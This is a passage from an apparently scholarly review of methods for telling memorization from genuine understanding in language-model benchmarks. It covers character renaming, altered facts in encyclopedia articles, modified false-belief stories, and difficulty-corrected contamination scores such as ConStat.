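Chang and colleagues compared stories that models remember well with stories they remember poorly, which is a sensible first step for any benchmark. But famous books also differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as how clearly they are written and how distinct their characters are, and any of these could affect the score. To find out whether a model relied on memory for a particular answer, a tester has to change the passage and see whether the answer changes.

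## Renaming characters and asking for gist: the character-understanding experiments

If a model attributes a line to Sheldon because it remembers the script of *The Big Bang Theory*, renaming him Jie Zhang might keep it from recalling the script without changing the plot or dialogue. Jiang and Ferraro built their experiments on this idea. They first posted the results in December 2024 and published a revised version in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3), ran each one three times per setting, and averaged the scores.

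### Tasks, prompts and new names

Four of the six tasks come from benchmarks described earlier: TVSHOWGUESS, PERSONET, FriendsQA and the CSI task. The fifth is coreference resolution in film screenplays, where the model works out which character a word such as "his" refers to. In the sixth, SummScreen, the model summarises a television episode from its transcript.

Jiang and Ferraro first tested speaker guessing with three prompts. In the baseline prompt, they asked the model only who the speakers were. In the "verbatim" prompt, they also told it to retrieve the names directly from its memory of the dialogue, without explaining its answer or inferring anything from traits or context. In the "gist" prompt, they told it to analyse relationships, key events and personality traits, match them with characters it knew, and not retrieve from memory who had said the lines.

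They then replaced the characters' names in one of three ways:

- **Masking.** Sheldon and Amy become P0 and P1.
- **Same-culture names.** They become Andrew and Sally.
- **Cross-culture names.** They become Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

The experiments used source identification to measure how much each kind of renaming disrupted memory. They drew on 200 passages of about 312 words each, five from each of 11 television series, 9 films and 20 novels.

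### What happened to the scores

With the original names, the verbatim prompt hardly changed any model's speaker-guessing scores. The gist prompt lowered them by roughly 10%, and GPT-4o lost about 8 points. In the first version of the paper, source identification fell from 96% to 74% with new names, and to 26% with only 25 words of text. Cross-culture names reduced source identification most in all three models, so Jiang and Ferraro used them for the main experiment, first alone and then with a gist prompt written for each task.

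Each cell below gives the score with the original names, with new names, and with new names plus the gist prompt.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guessing | 78.2 / 32.0 / 31.5 | 61.4 / 31.9 / 27.8 | 60.8 / 29.7 / 26.7 |
| Coreference | 58.3 / 49.6 / 47.5 | 56.7 / 48.3 / 48.1 | 47.4 / 34.6 / 32.3 |
| FriendsQA | 44.3 / 38.6 / 38.6 | 45.7 / 42.9 / 44.3 | 42.8 / 39.4 / 34.3 |
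| Summaries | 37.5 / 28.7 / 23.1 | 40.1 / 25.9 / 21.3 | 35.6 / 19.3 / 17.1 |
| CSI culprits | 50.1 / 32.9 / 31.7 | 48.3 / 34.7 / 32.7 | 45.1 / 29.8 / 23.7 |
| PERSONET | 56.0 / 52.0 / 54.0 | 62.0 / 46.0 / 44.0 | 44.0 / 40.0 / 38.0 |

The scores for speaker guessing, FriendsQA and PERSONET are percentages of exactly correct answers. Coreference and CSI use F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications. The summaries use ROUGE, which measures word overlap.

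Renaming the characters lowered all 18 scores, by 14 points on average. Adding the gist prompt lowered 15 of them further, but only by about 2 points on average. The largest drop was GPT-4o's in speaker guessing. This drop is 46.2 points in the table, 45.2 in the abstract, and both 45.8 and 46.2 in the introduction.

Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models had relied heavily on verbatim memory. In their view, the verbatim prompt made no difference because the models were already reciting, and the new names removed the surface cues that recitation depends on. They also contrast tasks about actions, such as speaker guessing and CSI, with tasks about motives, such as PERSONET and FriendsQA. They argue that a model can memorize the link between a catchphrase and Sheldon, but that memorized phrases help less in judging what a character feels or wants. This would explain why performance fell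 less on the tasks about motives.

FriendsQA doesn't fit that explanation well, since many of its questions are about plain facts. The passage contains the answer, which may be why its scores fell by only 3 to 6 points.

### Names are cues to content too

A character's name can lead a model to recall the exact words of a script, but also other information it has memorized about the character. In Jiang and Ferraro's example, Joey from *Friends* returns a lost wallet to Monica, and the question is which trait he displays. A person would answer "honest" because of what he did. Jiang and Ferraro worry that a model would instead recognise the show and answer from its memory of Joey's character. That mistake would come from gist memory, since a general impression of Joey doesn't require recalling any of the script's wording. If renaming Joey prevents the mistake, then renaming has blocked the use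 of gist memory.

A model may also still be able to recall much of the original wording after the characters are renamed. Suppose a tester replaces Ines and Tobias in the kitchen scene with Xiaoling and Jie. The flour, the hook, the missing key and the coat in August are still described in the original words. A model that has memorised the page might still continue to the line in which the man lays the key on the bread board. Replacing two names is a light rewording, and light rewording did not reliably stop recitation in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

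One of Jiang and Ferraro's results also suggests this. When the characters had new names, models scored higher at guessing speakers with the verbatim prompt than with the baseline prompt. Jiang and Ferraro attribute the difference to stronger reliance on memory. If they are right, the models still had some memory of the dialogue after the renaming.

Their evidence that renaming weakens verbatim memory comes from source identification, which doesn't isolate that kind of memory. One example passage is a conversation between Penny, Amy, Sheldon and Leonard that mentions Koothrappali. Anyone who has read a review of *The Big Bang Theory* could name the show. Even without the names, a model might recognise a series from its setting, its tone or the relationships between the characters. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4o could often identify novels from machine translations whose wording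 it could not have seen before. The fall from 96% to 74% therefore shows that names help a model recognise a work, and the fall to 26% shows that it needs a reasonable amount of text. Neither result measures how much of the text the model had memorized word for word.

Jiang and Ferraro also note that source identification and speaker guessing declined together across the different kinds of renaming, which they take as a sign that the loss of memory caused the lower scores. But stranger names could make a work harder to recognise and a conversation harder to follow, so the two could decline together even if the models were not reciting anything.

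### Why speaker guessing fell to chance

GPT-4o still recognised the source of 74% of the renamed passages, but its speaker-guessing score fell to the level of random guessing. Sang and colleagues calculated that a random guesser would score 36.6% on the whole TVSHOWGUESS test set and 31.6% on its *Friends* scenes. The three models scored between 29.7% and 32.0% when the characters were renamed.

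Losing access to a memory is one possible reason. Another is that arbitrary names change the speaker-guessing task. Suppose a page of the invented novel labels the speakers P0 and P1, and a note says that one of them is Xiaoling and the other is Jie. A model might remember that Tobias says "Nobody has been in the house but us", but even someone who had written the novel couldn't tell which new name belongs to Tobias unless something else on the page revealed it.

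This affects any estimate of how much the models remembered. If we took 32.0% as GPT-4o's inference rate r in the earlier formula, its original score of 78.2% would imply that it answered 68% of the questions from memory. That calculation is valid only if the renamed test contains the same information as the original. Otherwise, r is too low and the estimate of memory is too high.

Jiang and Ferraro anticipated the problem and gave the models short descriptions of the renamed characters, so that a model could match each speaker to one. GPT-4 wrote these descriptions from a conversation. When Jiang and Ferraro removed them, the scores hardly changed, which they take to mean that the descriptions had little influence on the models' decisions.

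Sang and colleagues' human study suggests why descriptions of this kind would not help much. Personality identified the speaker in only 7% of the *Friends* cases and 22% of the *Big Bang Theory* cases, while specific past events did so in 36% and 27%. Reading that Meilin, the new name for Ross, is vulnerable and recently divorced doesn't help identify who "went through this with Ben and Carol". A fairer test would supply earlier episodes with the same new names, so that a model could learn from the text that Meilin has a son called Ben.

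Missing background cannot be the full explanation either. About 54% of the *Friends* speakers in the human study could be identified without knowing earlier episodes, often because another character addressed them by name or the scene described them. Even a weak model should be able to work out that a speaker who gets the reply "Thank you, Cuixia" is Cuixia. A careful reader who identified all of these speakers and guessed the rest would score about 68%. This figure is rough because some clues may not survive renaming, but it is more than twice GPT-4o's score.

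The models may have been worse at using such clues than one would expect, or something in the renamed text may have misled them, possibly the gender of the names. According to the main text, the cross-culture names kept each character's gender, but the names listed for the *Friends* characters match a list that the appendix labels "with gender swap". In that list, Ross becomes Meilin, usually a woman's name, and Rachel becomes Yusong, usually a man's. In the *Friends* scene about coffee, a speaker assures Rachel that one cup won't affect her milk. Someone relying on the new names would take Meilin for the nursing mother and misidentify both characters. If Jiang and Ferraro used this list, some clues that should have helped the models would have led them to the wrong answer. That could also explain why DeepSeek V3 scored below chance on *Friends* (26.7%) with the gist prompt.

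### Problems with the renaming in other tasks

The speaker-guessing scores are the weakest basis for a general conclusion, but the other five tasks have their own difficulties.

Jiang and Ferraro renamed only the main characters in every task, because minor characters can outnumber them by dozens to one. For *CSI*, they list new names for five regulars: Grissom, Catherine, Nick, Sara and Brass. The culprit usually appears in only one episode, like Peter Berglund in their example, so he keeps his name. A model that remembered who did it could still give the right answer, and the clues against him are the same, but scores fell by 14 to 17 points.

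Perhaps the models no longer recognised the episode without Grissom's name, and so could not recall the culprit. The script may also have just become harder to follow, because Grissom and Catherine become Jingbo and Jingwen, which are easier to confuse, and the other characters still have English names. Testing the models on a script they had never seen, with and without the same kind of renaming, could separate these explanations. If renaming lowered the score there too, the new names themselves would be causing part of the drop.

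The published list of replacements for PERSONET comes from *The Count of Monte Cristo*. It gives four different new names to "Dantès", "The Count", "Monte Cristo" and "Abbé Busoni", who are all the same man. The novel keeps some of these identities separate for a while, but a reader of the original can see that "the Count" and "Monte Cristo" go together. After the renaming, nothing connects their replacements, "Nüxia" and "Mingxia". The priest Faria also gets two names, one for "Faria" and one for "Faria priest". Changes like these can remove evidence about a character that is needed to answer the question.

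The PERSONET scores are probably also very imprecise. All nine are multiples of 2, which suggests that the test used only 50 of the roughly 32,000 questions in the full dataset. If so, GPT-4o's 4-point drop amounts to two questions, its 2-point recovery with the gist prompt amounts to one, and each score has a standard error of about 7 points. Llama's 16-point drop, or eight questions, is more substantial.

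Jiang and Ferraro nevertheless argue from the small recoveries that memory can harm understanding. They examined errors and found cases in which a remembered but wrong association had misled the model. This can happen, as in the example of Joey and the wallet, but the scores don't show that it happened often enough to matter. The two scores that rose with the gist prompt, GPT-4o's on PERSONET and Llama's on FriendsQA, were still below the scores with the original names.

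Film scripts often refer to a character by first name, surname and nickname. If a replacement changes one of these and misses another, the model has to link two unrelated names in the coreference task. Summary scores depend on word overlap with a reference written by a fan of the show. If the reference kept the original names, a model would lose points whenever it correctly used the new ones.

The most direct way to test whether renaming made the tasks harder in general is to give the renamed versions to people. Jiang and Ferraro ran such a check, but with only three participants. They report its largest change as 2.2 points in the main text and 7.2 points in the appendix. A change of 2.2 points would be small beside most of the models' losses, while 7.2 would be larger than all of the losses on FriendsQA. With three participants, even the correct figure could not rule out a moderate effect.

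### Asking a model to use one kind of memory

Changing the prompt avoids all of these problems because the story stays intact, but the tester can't check whether the model followed the prompt. A model given the verbatim prompt may still use what it knows about Sheldon's personality, and one given the gist prompt may recall the exact line, then explain the answer in terms of personality. The tester sees only an answer and perhaps an explanation, which may not describe how the model reached the answer.

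The near-identical scores with the baseline and verbatim prompts are therefore ambiguous. The models may have recited in both cases, as Jiang and Ferraro believe, or they may have failed to follow the verbatim instruction and used the same mixture of wording, gist and inference each time.

The drop with the gist prompt is more informative because it shows that the instructions had some effect, but the cause of the drop is hard to identify. A model that obeys the prompt might do worse because it can't answer from verbatim memory. A model might also have recalled the correct speaker, then changed its answer after a long analysis of who sounded insecure. The verbatim prompt also forbids reasoning and explanation, while the gist prompt calls for analysis, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of the kind of memory from that of the amount of written reasoning.

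The gist prompt also doesn't measure inference from the passage, because it tells the model to match the speakers "with known characters", which requires stored knowledge of the show. A high score with this prompt would be welcome if the aim is for models to use background knowledge selectively, which is Jiang and Ferraro's goal in the revised version. But it would be little evidence of how the model would handle a new series. In their abstract, they describe the gist prompt as maintaining performance, which is hard to reconcile with the drop of about 10% in their main speaker-guessing experiment.

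They acknowledge that their results may depend on the exact phrasing of the prompts and suggest comparing the probabilities that models assign to answers. That would measure more finely how much each prompt affects a model's answers, though it would not identify the memory behind them either.

### Renaming with the answer left intact

All three models did worse on all six tasks after the characters were renamed, including the tasks where a reader could still find the answer. Some of the losses must come from damage to the text, so the 46-point drop cannot serve as an estimate of memorization. But GPT-4o recognised these famous shows easily, and the models' familiarity with them very likely explains some of the losses too. The original scores are therefore a poor guide to how well these models would understand unfamiliar fiction. The experiments don't determine how much of the familiarity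 was verbatim and how much was gist.

Other researchers have renamed characters in ways that avoid the worst problem of speaker guessing. Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, collected more than 500 mystery novels and short stories from Project Gutenberg and asked three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, to name the culprit. The models read the story, so the text shows them which renamed character is guilty. Gupta ran each test ten times and used the most frequent answer.

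Accuracy was highest with the original names. It dropped noticeably when Gupta swapped the names of all the characters, but less when the new names came from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood. The abstract gives the different impression that widely recognised names did particular harm. Gupta suggests that models benefit from names they know from training. There may be a simpler explanation if "swapped" means that the characters in a story exchanged names. In the Sherlock Holmes story "A Case of Identity", the culprit is James Windibank. If an innocent character is given his name, a model that remembers the solution will name the wrong culprit. If Windibank is called Ron Weasley instead, the remembered name no longer appears in the story, and the model has more reason to use the text.

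Swapping names in this way therefore tests something different from replacing them with new ones. A swap makes the model's memory of the story conflict with the passage, much as changing the outcome does, while new names only make that memory harder to use. These models are now old, but the point about test design doesn't depend on them.

The most careful renaming test so far, *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), evaluates models from 2026 on polite insults in *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese costume drama. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on being "truly blessed" to have conceived in just a few days. Everyone present knows the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark casts doubt on who the father is. The models answer multiple-choice questions about what a speaker really means, what a particular listener privately concludes,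 or whether a remark is sincere.

The answers are interpretations, so a model never has to guess which new name belongs to whom. Kang and colleagues also replaced aliases and titles that contained names, but kept each character's rank and relationships. They used programs to check that every replacement could be reversed and two language models to look for inconsistencies. They removed 17 questions that depended on a name or had unresolved problems, and tested the remaining 508 with two sets of new names. The models answered without extended reasoning.

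| Model | Original names | First new set | Second new set | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9% | 58.1% | 58.3% | −9.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 56.7% | 59.8% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5% | 52.4% | 53.0% | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the drama | 63.4% | 64.2% | 64.0% | +0.7 |

Qwen3.8-Max lost almost 10 points with each new set of names, so an unlucky choice of names probably doesn't explain the drop. DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss is less certain. Its scores with the two new sets differ by about 3 points, nearly as much as its average loss, so a tester who used only one set could have reported a drop of either 2 or 5 points. Qwen3.8-Max led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 6 points with the original names, but the two were level once the characters were renamed.

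Kang and colleagues describe their test as a measure of sensitivity to character names, and it can't show more than that. The extra 10 points could come from remembered scenes, from fan discussions of what a particular remark meant, or from general knowledge of who hates whom at court. That general knowledge would be fair background for interpreting the congratulation, whose meaning depends on something everyone in the room already knows. A model that recognises the rival by name can recall how rarely the Emperor visits her, even if the scene doesn't mention it.

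The last row of the table also shows a limit of renaming. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 338 worked examples from the same drama, its score on these questions rose by 27 points, and the gain remained under both sets of new names. The model had apparently learned more than facts tied to particular names, perhaps a general ability to recognise veiled insults. However, the same training raised its scores on two outside tests of sarcasm by only about 5 and 3 points. Those tests are scored differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but much of the 27-point gain may be shallow generalization.

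## Changing the facts of a familiar text

When a tester renames a story's characters, a model may score lower either because it no longer recalls the story or because the new text is harder to follow. If the tester instead changes the facts so that the text supports a different answer, the model's wrong answers can help show why it failed. Suppose a new version of the kitchen scene puts the key in Ines's coat pocket and adds a lodger, Bruno, who was also in the house. A model that answers "Tobias", when nothing in the new version points to him, has probably recalled the novel, while one that answers "Bruno" has probably misread the scene.

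The old-answer rate is the share of a model's errors that match the answer to the original text. It is useful only if there are at least three possible answers. If only Ines and Tobias are in the house, every error matches the old answer, whatever caused it. The tester can then only check whether the model does worse than guessing, since a confused model should still be right about half the time.

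### New facts in encyclopedia articles

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed the facts in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. They wrote 12 questions for each article. Some require only finding a fact in the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about time, or another kind of inference. Each of these four types includes one question whose answer changes when the facts change, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the text does not answer, for which the model should say that it cannot tell.

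The researchers then produced ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its names, numbers and dates. Rules for each article kept the new facts consistent. For example, if the original reports 9 injured, 5 dead and 14 casualties in total, the new figures must also add up. The rules also kept events in the same order and people's ages realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them. The checkers spent about two hours on each article and had to intervene in almost half of the question-answer pairs.

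One fictitious article describes a country called Velanthor, which was liberated in 1938 and has had its current system of government since 1949. One question is how many years passed between the two, and the correct answer is 11. The original is evidently the article on France, where the dates are 1944 and 1958 and the answer is 14. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small open model, answered 9, which is neither the correct answer nor the original one.

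This was typical. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed on the reasoning questions (all except those that only require finding a fact) and the old-answer rate that Tighidet and colleagues report.

| Model | Answer changed | Answer unchanged | Old-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −8.0 | +0.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −7.0 | −3.3 | 2.2% |
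| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.6 | −1.6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.5 | −4.2 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.5 | −0.5 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | +1.5 | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −8.1 | −3.2 | 1.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | 2.5% |

All nine drops in the first column are statistically significant. Most models dropped furthest on inference questions, where OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 15.7 points. Yet the models rarely gave the old answer, and Tighidet and colleagues conclude that recalling a stored answer instead of reasoning is not the main cause of the errors.

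The old-answer rates are lower than a simple count would give. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers calculated the share of old answers among the errors on each question, then averaged over all questions, counting those without errors as zero. A model that makes few errors therefore gets a low rate even if many of them are old answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 325 errors on 300 reasoning questions, each asked in ten versions. Its rate of 2.0% could mean anywhere from about 6 to 60 old answers, or 2% to 18% of its errors. For the other models, the upper limit is between 3% and 15%. The conclusion still holds because most errors must have been something other than old answers, but it is less clear-cut for the strongest model than the published figure suggests.

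Another reason for caution is that replacing every name removes the cues for recall. The name Velanthor is unlikely to cue facts about France, so a model may never retrieve the number 14. Tighidet and colleagues therefore tested four models on versions that kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates. The old-answer rates, calculated in the same way, were still only 2.0% to 3.2%, though for Claude this means that up to 28% of errors could be old answers. This test is more convincing because the names could still prompt the old answer, which the text no longer supported.

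### How familiarity can help without supplying the answer

In the formula for models A and B, a model loses points on changed stories because it gives remembered answers that are no longer right. The models in *MemoReason* lost about 7 points, but their wrong answers were mostly not the remembered ones, so familiarity with the original text must have helped them in some other way.

A familiar name comes with information that makes a text easier to follow. Someone who knows about France doesn't have to work out that Charles de Gaulle is a person and the Fifth Republic a system of government. A reader of the Velanthor article does have to work this out for the corresponding names, Tarvien Molquesp and the Sovereign Pact Stability Council. Memory can also help a model correct its mistakes. A model that subtracts 1944 from 1958 and gets 12 might correct itself because the result conflicts with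 what it has memorized about France. In the fictitious version, the same slip would go uncorrected and produce an answer such as 9. Tighidet and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but losing either of these benefits would lower the score without producing old answers.

The fictitious texts may also be worse than the originals. The Velanthor article calls the Sovereign Pact Stability Council "a semi-presidential system", although a council is not a system of government. People checked the articles for consistency, but Tighidet and colleagues report no human scores on the original and fictitious versions, so some of the drop could also occur with human readers.

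The questions with unchanged answers partly control for this. If the new texts were harder to read, scores on those questions should have fallen too, but they fell significantly for only three of the nine models. The control is only partial because an answer that stays the same when names, numbers and dates are replaced probably depends less on such details. When the answer did change, all nine models also got worse at just finding it in the text, by 2 to 9 points. Either they had been recalling some of the original answers from memory, or they are less reliable at copying unfamiliar names and numbers.

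If familiarity comes from repeated exposure, articles whose original names are common in the training data should have lost the most accuracy. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often those names occur in OLMo 3 7B Think's public training data and found no clear relationship between the count and the drop in accuracy. However, an average count of names is a crude measure of how well a model knows an article.

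A text that mixes real and invented facts can contradict a model's training data, whereas a fully invented one mostly can't. Tighidet and colleagues tested whether this affects scores by replacing between 10% and 90% of the names, numbers and dates in articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the original articles, 91.9% with 80% replaced and 92.3% with everything replaced. Five other models also scored lowest with between 50% and 80% replaced, and a seventh model's scores levelled off. This fits the idea that conflicting facts cause extra errors, but each of the six rose less than one point from its lowest score when everything was replaced, which could be chance.

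Writing out reasoning before the answer (chain of thought) raised scores but did not remove the advantage of familiar facts. OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons at length, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on the original reasoning questions and by 12.6 on the fictitious ones. For GPT-OSS 20B, the gap between original and fictitious articles was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort, though the change was not significant. Testers therefore can't assume that chain of thought stops a model from relying on prior knowledge.

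Models' scores have dropped far more on other altered tests. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes school-level problems with subtly changed conditions, on which models often scored over 50% lower than on the originals. Longer reasoning did not seem to help. The drops were probably larger because the changed conditions made the familiar method wrong. In *MemoReason*, the usual method still works, since a model can subtract one date from another whichever country the article describes.

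Stories may also differ from encyclopedia articles. A Wikipedia introduction contains dozens of facts, most of which people rarely discuss. A famous mystery has one solution, which every summary repeats, and the original culprit would still be among the suspects in an altered version. Models would probably give the old answer more often there, so we can't use the low rates in *MemoReason* to predict results on fiction.

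### Altered false-belief stories

The best-studied alterations of stories come from research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that she will look in the basket. Psychologists have used variants of this story for decades, so a language model could learn the usual answer from the research literature without learning to track beliefs.

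In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested GPT-3.5, which did well on standard versions of these tasks. In one of them, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, and John comes back. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability to the correct answer, that John thinks the cat is in the basket.

Ullman then replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one. John should now see the cat in the box when he enters the room, but GPT-3.5 assigned a 94% probability to the chest and 0% to the box. In another version, with the original containers, Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark had moved the cat to the box himself, but GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket.

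GPT-3.5 could have made these errors just by following the usual script, in which the character looks in the original location, without remembering this particular story about a cat. Following a script is closer to the MuSR checklist than to memory of one story's plot. But a model that overlooked the word "transparent" would make the same error even if it had never come across a false-belief story.

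Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out what GPT-4 was missing. In one of their 14 scenarios, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that says "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The question is which of the two she loves eating, and the answer should be ice cream. The researchers added different details to the scenarios and ran each version 20 times:

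| Detail in the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

The first score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so GPT-4 systematically favoured the label. Pi and colleagues conclude that it failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognise the contents. The jump to 90% is evidence against pure recitation, since a model that only repeated a script should not change its answer because of a few extra words. However, those words come close to stating the answer, so GPT-4 might have followed the script until the text openly contradicted it.

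People have trouble with some of these stories too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that both people and models answered almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. The GPT models did poorly on alterations like Ullman's, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the variants. The researchers could not tell whether people and models were following a familiar script or had failed to consider physical details such as transparency. An alteration that looks trivial to its designer may therefore make a story harder for people as well as models, so a model's failure on it is weak evidence of memorization.

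#### Results from newer models

Later models may have trained on Ullman's published stories, so De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones with the same kinds of alteration for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model, all with extended reasoning, and also ran Claude without it. The models solved most of the stories. Claude earned 10 of 14 points with extended reasoning and 7 without.

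Nearly all the models still failed on two altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is at school. In the other, Adu puts the flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu should see the flower as soon as he returns, but the models predicted that he would look in the old place. On the aquarium story, only GPT-5 earned any credit, and that was partial. A summary of Claude's reasoning about the suitcase calls the story "a classic false belief task".

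That remark suggests Claude had followed a script. De Haan and colleagues think it more likely that the models could not picture the scene. But the models with extended reasoning mostly succeeded on a story about a see-through shoebox with a misleading label, so transparency alone was not the obstacle. The shoebox story states that you can see what is inside, while the flower stories leave the reader to infer this. Pi and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4.

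The flower stories are also somewhat ambiguous. They don't say that Adu looks around, and asking where he "will look for" the flower suggests that he hasn't seen it yet. A careful person might give the answer the researchers marked as wrong. With one story for each alteration and no human scores, the result isn't enough to establish whether the models relied on a script.

Stories in which the character is *not* mistaken offer a cleaner test. De Haan and colleagues cite results from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded benchmark in the Sally–Anne style that includes both false and true beliefs. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, got 99.5% right when the character had a false belief and 28.5% when the belief was true, so a test with only false-belief stories would have made it look nearly perfect. o1-preview had a similar gap, scoring 100% on false beliefs and 36% on true ones. Both models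 apparently treated most characters as mistaken, as they would if they had learned a script from false-belief tests. GPT-4o had the opposite bias, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones.

Models can also recall research about a test and apply it where it doesn't fit. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an experiment with four containers instead of the usual two. Alice puts her violin in the blue one, and her sister moves it to the red one while Alice is outside. GPT-5 predicted that 80–85% of people would choose blue, but only 59–71% did. In about half of its reasoning traces, it mentioned published findings that 80–90% of people choose the original container, but those studies typically used two containers. This looks like an error from gist memory of a body of research rather than a story.

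The remaining failures can have causes other than recall. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), leading models now often pass short Sally–Anne tests but still do worse than people on harder ones with more events and characters. Scores rose substantially when a separate formal system parsed the story and tracked its events. Many of the errors must therefore have come from losing track of events, which can also happen in a new story.

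### Known fiction with new names or new histories

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the culprit in 84% of the stories in Gupta's WHODUNIT mystery benchmark, and that replacing the characters' names lowered this by only about 1–3%. A small drop is unsurprising, since the full text normally gives the culprit's new name.

Gupta reports accuracy but not how often the wrong answers named the original culprit. That number would be especially useful for the versions with *Harry Potter* names, where the original name could only have come from memory. It would be harder to interpret when characters swap names, because a model that misread the plot could also pick the innocent character who now has the culprit's name.

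*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses unaltered novels and short, invented accounts of their characters' earlier lives. A model has to decide whether each account is consistent with the book. In one example, the priest Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* joins the Jesuits, goes to India and studies an ancient medical text. This contradicts the novel, where he never shows any medical expertise. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o wrote the accounts, and four people who knew the books well labelled them. The benchmark contains 795 accounts of 40 characters from 13 books.

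A model can't have memorized the answers, because the accounts were new. It may still remember the plot, and Yu and colleagues measured how far that goes by testing models with and without passages from the book. These are the results on 100 of the accounts, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Without the book | With passages from the book |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 55.7% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 62.0% |
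| DeepSeek R1 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 63.3% |

People who knew the books got 82% right, so the task is difficult but mostly solvable. Always answering "consistent" would score about 55% on the full benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above that without being given any of the novel's text, and adding passages lowered its score. It may have known the plots, or it may have judged how plausible each account sounded. Either way, a model can't recall the answer to a new question about an old story, but it can still use gist memory.

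The old-answer rate doesn't help here because there are two possible answers and no original answer to repeat. Yu and colleagues instead had people check the models' explanations. In its best run without the book, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer for a valid reason in only 43% of cases, compared with 79% for people. Scoring answers alone would have given it credit for many flawed arguments.

WHODUNIT and PRELUDE leave the original solution and ending in place. Changing these properly takes a lot of work. In *MemoReason*, a few paragraphs of encyclopedia text needed an average of 8 to 57 consistency rules, depending on the subject. A mystery novel has clues throughout, and if the tester missed one that incriminated the original culprit, a model could reach the old answer by reading carefully.

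A short scene, such as the one in the kitchen, is easier to rewrite completely so that Ines is the culprit. People who don't know the novel can then read only one of the two versions. If they identify Ines in the new scene as often as Tobias in the old one, a model's lower score on the new scene is unlikely to mean that the new scene is harder. Making the same kind of change to a newly written story would show how often the model gives the old answer just because it overlooked the change.

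## Comparing scores on reworded, new and related tests

Rewriting a whole novel so that a different character is guilty is rarely practical. A tester can instead keep the original test and add a second one, called the reference benchmark. If the model scores 80% on questions about famous novels and 60% on questions about unknown ones, the difference may be due to memory, or the unknown novels may be harder. If they are harder, a model with no memory of either set would also score lower on them.

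### Using other models to correct for difficulty

The ConStat method of Dekoninck and colleagues estimates the difference in difficulty by giving both tests to other models. The tester finds where the suspect model ranks among them on the reference benchmark, then looks up the score at the same rank on the original test. That is the expected score, and anything above it is the excess:

δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M))

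Here S(M) is model M's score on the original test, S_ref(M) is its score on the reference benchmark, and H is the correction for difficulty. H converts a reference score into a percentile among the other models, then converts that percentile into a score on the original test. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The original test is much harder, so H gives an expected score of 37%. The model scores 72%, which is 35 points higher than expected. Without the correction, the excess would be 12 points, the difference between 72 and 60.

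The correction can also make a gap smaller. Suppose five other models score 40, 48, 55, 60 and 70% on new stories, and 45, 53, 61, 66 and 75% on famous ones. Model B, which has memorized the plots of half the famous stories, scores 60% on the new stories and 80% on the famous ones. Its expected score on the famous ones is 66%, so its excess is 14 points rather than 20.

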